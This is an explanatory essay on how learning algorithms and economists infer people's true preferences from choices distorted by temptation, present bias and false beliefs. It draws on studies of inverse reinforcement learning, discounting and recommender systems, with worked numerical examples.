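Each kind of evidence can mislead in its own way. People may accept contracts out of politeness or confusion, make hopeful forecasts, and say what they think an interviewer wants to hear, and their happiness may change for reasons unrelated to the choice. When several kinds of evidence agree, such an error is less likely to explain them all, unless they are all open to the same one. Politeness could lead a smoker both to tell a bank's representative that he wants to quit and to sign the contract she offers, but it could not make a data-entry worker type faster on payday. Kaur and colleagues have a strong case partly because the workers' choices of targets agree with the payday increase in their typing speed, which was observed without asking them about self-control.

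But pieces of evidence can also agree because they all come from one judgment, which may be mistaken. Suppose that Emily, before she quits her doctorate, pays a deposit that she will lose if she misses a week in the laboratory. She tells everyone that she wants to be a chemist, blocks distracting websites, and regrets taking a day off. An economist would probably conclude from this that she values chemistry and that quitting is the temptation. Yet she pays the deposit, gives her answers and feels regret because she thinks she ought to stay, so none of these is independent evidence that she is right.

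Monthly surveys of Emily's happiness might suggest something different, since her answers would probably get worse as she became more restless and sad. But a smoker in his first month without cigarettes may be miserable too, and few people would conclude that he values smoking more than his health. Before we treat Emily's unhappiness as a sign that she should leave and his as something to endure, we need to know what chemistry means to her and what cigarettes mean to him, and we can't learn enough about that from a contract or a questionnaire.

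## How a learning algorithm can allow for such failures

Programs that learn what people want, such as recommendation systems, often have only a log of what people did, whereas a friend can ask Emily what chemistry means to her. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to make these programs account for weakness of will, so that they can still work out what someone values from a log with many lapses.

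### Errors that point one way

Researchers who infer people's goals by inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that mistakes are random, and rarer when more is at stake. In the usual formula, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to e^(αV), where V is the option's value to him and α measures how reliably he picks the better option. If α is 0, he chooses at random, and if it is very large, he almost never makes a mistake.

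If not smoking is worth 1 more to a man than smoking, and α is 1, the formula predicts that he will refrain about 73 per cent of the time. However low α is, the formula never makes the worse of two options more likely than the better one. So if a man smokes on nine evenings out of ten, a program that uses this formula will infer that he values smoking more, by about 2.2 if α is 1. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over a longer record, but a craving after dinner pushes him the same way every evening. If he really values quitting more, a thousand evenings of data will only make the program assign a higher probability to the wrong answer.

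### Alice and Beth look for lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) kept some random error but added two systematic causes of bad choices, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Its examples are about people walking through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but on the way she passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. No consistent preference explains this well. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to another branch of the shop that was nearer, and if she had preferred the café, she would have kept walking.

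Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to her and a meal at the café is worth 12, and that a meal *d* steps away is worth its full value divided by 1 + *d*.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 5 | 1.00 | |
| Second doughnut shop | 6 | 0.86 | 6.00 |
| Café, short route | 8 | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| Café, long route | 10 | 1.09 | |

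Alice sets out for the café because it has the highest value at the start. When she reaches the door of the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café only 4. Alice is naive and did not expect this. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She foresees that the short route would end in a doughnut, which is worth only 0.86 to her when she sets out, so she takes the long route to avoid the shop.

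An observer who knows how Alice discounts, and that a doughnut is worth 6 to her, can work backwards from her choices to the value she places on the café. It must be worth more than 9, or she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and less than 18, or she would have walked past the second one.

Evans and colleagues assume that the observer knows less. Their program starts with a wide range of possibilities for how much the walker values each restaurant, how steeply she discounts, whether she is naive or sophisticated, how often she errs at random and which restaurants she thinks are open. It then uses Bayes' rule to make each combination more or less probable according to how well it predicts the walk. Often several explanations remain plausible. For example, Beth's long route passes a noodle shop. If the shop is closed, she may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles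 and not known that it was closed.

In another example, the walker eats at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour like Beth's. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. If it did not allow for time inconsistency, it would infer that she prefers doughnuts and attribute the detour to random error.

Evans and colleagues then tested whether people would draw similar conclusions. In one experiment, 120 people saw earlier walks suggesting that the walker preferred the café, then saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They rated four explanations and gave the highest ratings to Alice giving in to temptation and Beth avoiding it. In a second experiment, 71 people knew nothing about the walker's tastes or beliefs and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked temptation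 lower.

The third experiment is less convincing. Fifty people saw the two doughnut meals and the one café meal, and 54 per cent said the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's 59 per cent. But 27 people out of 50 is too close to half to show that people lean towards the café. The percentages also measure different things, because the first is the share of people who gave that answer and the second is the program's confidence in it. If everyone had been 59 per cent confident that the walker preferred the café, everyone should have given that answer.

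The walkers were fictional, so the experiments could test only whether the program's guesses resemble people's. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than this.

### What a lapse can reveal

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to include. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried instead to learn a person's way of planning from data. To separate goals from planning, they still had to assume either that the program was given the person's goals in some tasks or that the person planned almost perfectly. Learning how someone plans could work better than relying on a wrong assumption about it, but the approximate method this required lost more accuracy than the learning gained.

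Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much a program could learn about someone's goals if it already had the right model of their bias. They simulated eight departures from perfect planning, including hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness and excessive optimism. All except a distorted sense of gains and losses could, at some strength, reveal more about a person's goals than perfect planning did.

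A lapse can reveal more about what someone values than well-planned behaviour does. Someone who does not discount will walk to the café whenever it is worth more than 6 to her, so her walk shows only that its value is above 6, whereas Alice's lapse shows that the café is worth between 9 and 18 to her. Similarly, in an example from Chan and colleagues, a driver who plans well merges in the same way however much she likes speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed reveals this by starting to overtake.

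The benefit depends on having the right model of people's biases. When Chan and colleagues' program treated biased people as if they only made random errors, its estimates of what they wanted could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Modelling the right type of bias still helped when the assumed strength was slightly wrong. These results come from simulations because experimenters could score guesses about real people only if they already knew what those people wanted, which is what the program is meant to infer.

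### Measuring present bias from a sequence of choices

If the strength of someone's bias matters, it would help to measure it from the same record of choices. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, worked out when this is possible for sophisticated people with β–δ discounting. It requires further assumptions, because any values of β and δ can fit any record if the person has suitable tastes.

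The observer needs something that changes the person's future without changing what the current options are worth now, such as the later charge that separated Amir from Ben. Abbring and colleagues use the price of rival brands of margarine. A rival brand's price today does not affect how much a household enjoys its usual brand, but it helps predict later prices, and so whether becoming loyal to the usual brand is a good idea.

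Choices over two periods reveal only the product of β and δ. Suppose one smoker has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1, while another has a β of 0.625 and a δ of 0.8. Both give half weight to a charge due in the next period. For a charge due one period later, the first gives a weight of 0.5 and the second 0.4, so an observer needs at least three periods to tell them apart. Abbring and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, two suitable comparisons leave a limited number of possible pairs of β and δ, sometimes only one.

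In practice the method is not very precise. In simulations by Abbring and colleagues, the product βδ was easy to estimate, but β and δ were hard to estimate separately because they affect choices in similar ways. The researchers suggest looking directly for preference reversals, or for people willing to restrict their own later choices, as in the commitment experiments. They also applied the method to real purchases of margarine, but Abbring and Iskhakov withheld those results when they released the work in 2025, after Daljord's death, because the data had not been cleared for publication.

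The proof does not extend easily to naive people like Alice. It also assumes that one option has a value of zero, which an observer cannot test from the choices, so it is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that goals remain ambiguous even to an observer who knows exactly how someone discounts.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Some people choose badly because they do not yet know what they like. A woman new to films might sit through a dozen westerns before discovering that she prefers thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can learn about such a person's tastes while she is still learning them herself.

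They first assume only that, on average, her choices fall less and less short of the best one. An observer who always guesses that she likes her latest choice best will then do almost as well as she does. But he may never learn how much she likes anything else. If she always watches thrillers, he can't tell whether she dislikes every other kind of film or enjoys them all equally.

The observer can learn more about her if she chooses according to the usual formula and her estimates of what she likes become accurate over time. Suppose α is 1 and she settles on watching thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and westerns 10 per cent. Thrillers are then worth about 0.7 more to her than comedies, and comedies about 1.1 more than westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove limits on how wrong such estimates can be, but they did not test the method on people or in simulations.

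Both approaches assume that people make fewer mistakes as they gain experience. Under either one, we would infer that a man who has smoked against his better judgment for twenty years has learned that he likes smoking.

### Making an option fail

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies another kind of mistake that may not fade. Its simulated users repeatedly choose between options that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and learn from what they think happened. Some are biased and misperceive the results. An observer sees only the users' choices.

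Suppose an app works 40 per cent of the time, but a biased user remembers half of its failures as successes. He will think it works 70 per cent of the time and behave exactly like an unbiased user of an app that does. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of observation can distinguish the two users if the bias is fixed in this way. When they tried several methods of classifying simulated users from up to 800 choices each, the methods did no better than guessing.

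In confirmation bias, by contrast, the more confident people are in an option, the more likely they are to dismiss its failures. A user with this bias may stay with a bad option forever. An observer may be able to detect the bias by making the option fail repeatedly on purpose, because an unbiased user would soon give up while a biased one would explain the failures away and continue.

Biechy and colleagues simulated this with users who already strongly favoured one option. If users had to keep choosing it, the best test needed 16 rounds to bring its two error rates down to a total of 10 per cent. If users could choose freely, it needed 27 rounds, but unbiased users had about 10 forced failures on average instead of 16. The method can be useless against a fixed bias. For instance, a user who overlooks some successes but always notices failures will see forced failures the same way everyone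 else does.

Biechy and colleagues do not recommend forcing failures on real users. They point out that 16 failures in a row would drive people away, and that fabricating results should be forbidden. Their biased users are wrong about the facts rather than weak-willed, so forced failures do not test for temptation. A smoker may know exactly what cigarettes do to him. To find out whether temptation explains his smoking, an observer would do better to remove the packet from the table or offer him the choice a day ahead.

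### Comparing clicks with ratings

A less intrusive approach uses two kinds of data that temptation affects to different degrees. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that each film offers a user some *enrichment*, which is what the user really wants from it, and some *temptation*, which is its immediate appeal. Both affect what people watch and how they rate it afterwards, but enrichment counts for more in the ratings, because people reflect more when they rate a film than when they choose one.

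Suppose enrichment has a weight of 25 per cent in a student's choices and 75 per cent in his ratings, which are typical values in Anwar and colleagues' simulations. The table includes two things he could do instead of watching a film.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Thriller | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Scrolling on his phone | 1 | 5 | 4 | |
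| Studying for an exam | 9 | 2 | 3.75 | |

The student does whatever has the highest choice score. If he would otherwise be scrolling, recommending the documentary does no good because he will ignore it. The thriller is better, since he will watch it and gain 5 instead of 1. But if he would otherwise be studying, the thriller will leave him 4 worse off. The platform should then recommend either the documentary, because he will turn it down, or nothing. Anwar or one of his co-authors once kept a DVD of the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months, returned it unwatched, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight.

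A platform does not know these numbers, so Anwar and colleagues propose a way to estimate them. The method needs a record of what the platform recommended, what each user chose and how they rated it, including when they chose something off the platform, and a survey of how worthwhile users' other activities usually are. A program then looks for values of enrichment and temptation that come close to the ratings and make each chosen option score higher than the ones the user passed over.

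One film's two scores don't determine its enrichment. The documentary's scores would also fit a student whose ratings depended only on enrichment and whose choices depended only on temptation. Its enrichment would then be 6.5 and its temptation 3.5. Anwar and colleagues therefore add assumptions about what films have in common for all users and how individual tastes vary.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, who each made 50 choices after a warm-up period. In the scenarios they report, it gave users more enrichment than recommendations based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone, even when the program had to estimate the numbers. When the alternatives off the platform were tempting but poor, recommendations based on clicks beat those based on ratings, but only because they kept users away from something worse.

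Their second test used real ratings from the film website MovieLens. The data did not include which films users had been offered, so Anwar and colleagues reconstructed plausible recommendations from the dates of the ratings. They estimated each film's enrichment and temptation from these, treated the estimates as the truth, and simulated users choosing accordingly. The new method again did best, but the simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes real users do, so the test does not show that it would help real users.

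### Teaching a system to ignore one's impulses

Users may be able to act before a platform changes its methods. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) considers what they could do about a system designed only to keep them engaged. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a reflective part of the user decides whether to start, and an impulsive part determines how long she continues.

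Shirali imagines someone who wants calm music while she works but gets carried away by songs from a favourite singer. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer 8. The system recommends the singer because she listens for longer. She can teach it otherwise by refusing, but each refusal costs her 8 now and brings her only 2 more on each later occasion. If most other users like the singer best, Shirali's model implies that refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. The number of steps over which she plans must be greater than

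value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

This is 10/2, or 5 steps. If the singer were worth 9 to her, it would be 10 steps. Somebody who looks less far ahead will keep accepting the singer, and the system will keep recommending her. The people who most need to correct the system are impatient, so they are the least likely to find correcting it worthwhile.

A small button that is a burden to press can help. In the example, suppose the user listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music, and pressing the button reduces her payoff by 1. She can then show that she is not interested without refusing every time, and the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The burden of pressing the button makes her signal informative. Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them and that the system has already learned how each kind of user behaves. The results are mathematical,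 and no experiment has yet shown whether real users would press such a button for this reason.

### Colin and Huck

None of these methods represents whether the person could have resisted. This can matter, as it does for Colin, who smokes whenever there is a packet on the table. Evans and colleagues' program could attribute his smoking to steep discounting or random error, but either explanation implies that he would smoke less if each cigarette carried a large immediate fine, and he would not. Shirali's model comes closest to representing compulsion, because the user cannot control when she stops listening, but she is always free not to start. In Anwar and colleagues' model, a user whose choices depended only on temptation would still leave one tempting film for a more tempting one, and the model does not specify whether he could have done otherwise.

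Huckleberry Finn presents a different problem because his behavior closely resembles Alice's. He sets off for the shore to report Jim but does something else when the moment comes. A program that explains such reversals by discounting would probably infer that Huck wanted to turn Jim in and gave in to a last-minute temptation. The letter that Huck tears up in chapter 31 might correct that inference, since a passing temptation should have been weaker with Jim out of sight.

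Emily's values are harder to infer, because all her calm decisions suggest the wrong answer. Her ratings would not help either if she gave every chemistry lecture five stars because she thought a future chemist should enjoy it. Anwar and colleagues' program would then count the lectures as enriching and whatever she watched instead as a temptation. The rule that a person's latest choice is her favourite would be right about Emily on the day she quit, but it would also imply that Alice had wanted a doughnut all along.
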